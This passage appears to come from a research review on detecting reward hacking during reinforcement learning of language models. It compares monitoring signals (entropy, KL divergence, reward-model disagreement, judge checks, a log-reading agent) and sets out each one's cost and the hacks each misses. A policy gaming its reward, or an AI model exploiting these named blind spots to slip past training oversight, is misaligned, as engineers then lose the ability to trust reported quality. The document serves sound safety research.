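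This accuracy does not show that the agent can give early warning. The agent can see what the policy eventually learned and then search backwards, so an estimate of step 86 does not mean that it could have raised an alarm then. The comparison also covers only runs that hacked, so it cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Unlike an entropy curve, the agent names the suspected exploit and cites examples, which helps an engineer repair the reward.

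*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests the "self-internalization gap", a signal much closer to entropy that uses the policy's own log-probabilities and needs no judge. In medical and science tasks, the gap tracked quality as measured by stronger judges, and it detected when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving. Measurements of a policy's probabilities that take little compute can therefore contain information about quality, even though average entropy has performed poorly as a signal.

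### Costs, blind spots and a role for entropy

| Signal | Cost during training | True-quality labels | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | Almost none | Needed to set a threshold | Hacks that leave the spread of outputs unchanged |
| KL divergence | One pass through the reference model, already included with a KL penalty | Needed to set a threshold | Hacks that need little drift |
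| Reward-model disagreement | Several scores per answer | Needed to set a threshold | Errors the reward models share |
| MOP | Training InfoRM and running it on sampled answers | Needed to confirm that outliers are hacks | Hacks that look ordinary to InfoRM |
| Regular quality checks | Tens to thousands of judgements per check | Needed at every check | Errors the judge shares, and declines between checks |
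| PRIME questions | Three questions per test program, plus grading | Needed to build the test set | Unfamiliar exploits, and whether the policy is using what it knows |
| Log-reading agent | A long agent run over saved answers | Not needed to run it | Changes too subtle to notice in the answers |

Entropy is the easiest of these signals to measure, but an engineer can safely use it as a first alarm and check quality less often only if it catches most hacks. Nobody knows what share of hacks a two-sided entropy alarm would detect, so the evidence supports using entropy only as one input among several, as in the rule from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

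Even the case for this role rests more on entropy being easy to measure than on proven benefit. Researchers could test whether entropy adds anything to the other inputs by including it in Abahana's regression and scoring the system on new training runs. The planted flaws that Wang and colleagues used would suit this test because the start of hacking is known. Hacking also never occurred in two of the eight settings, so researchers could check for false alarms.
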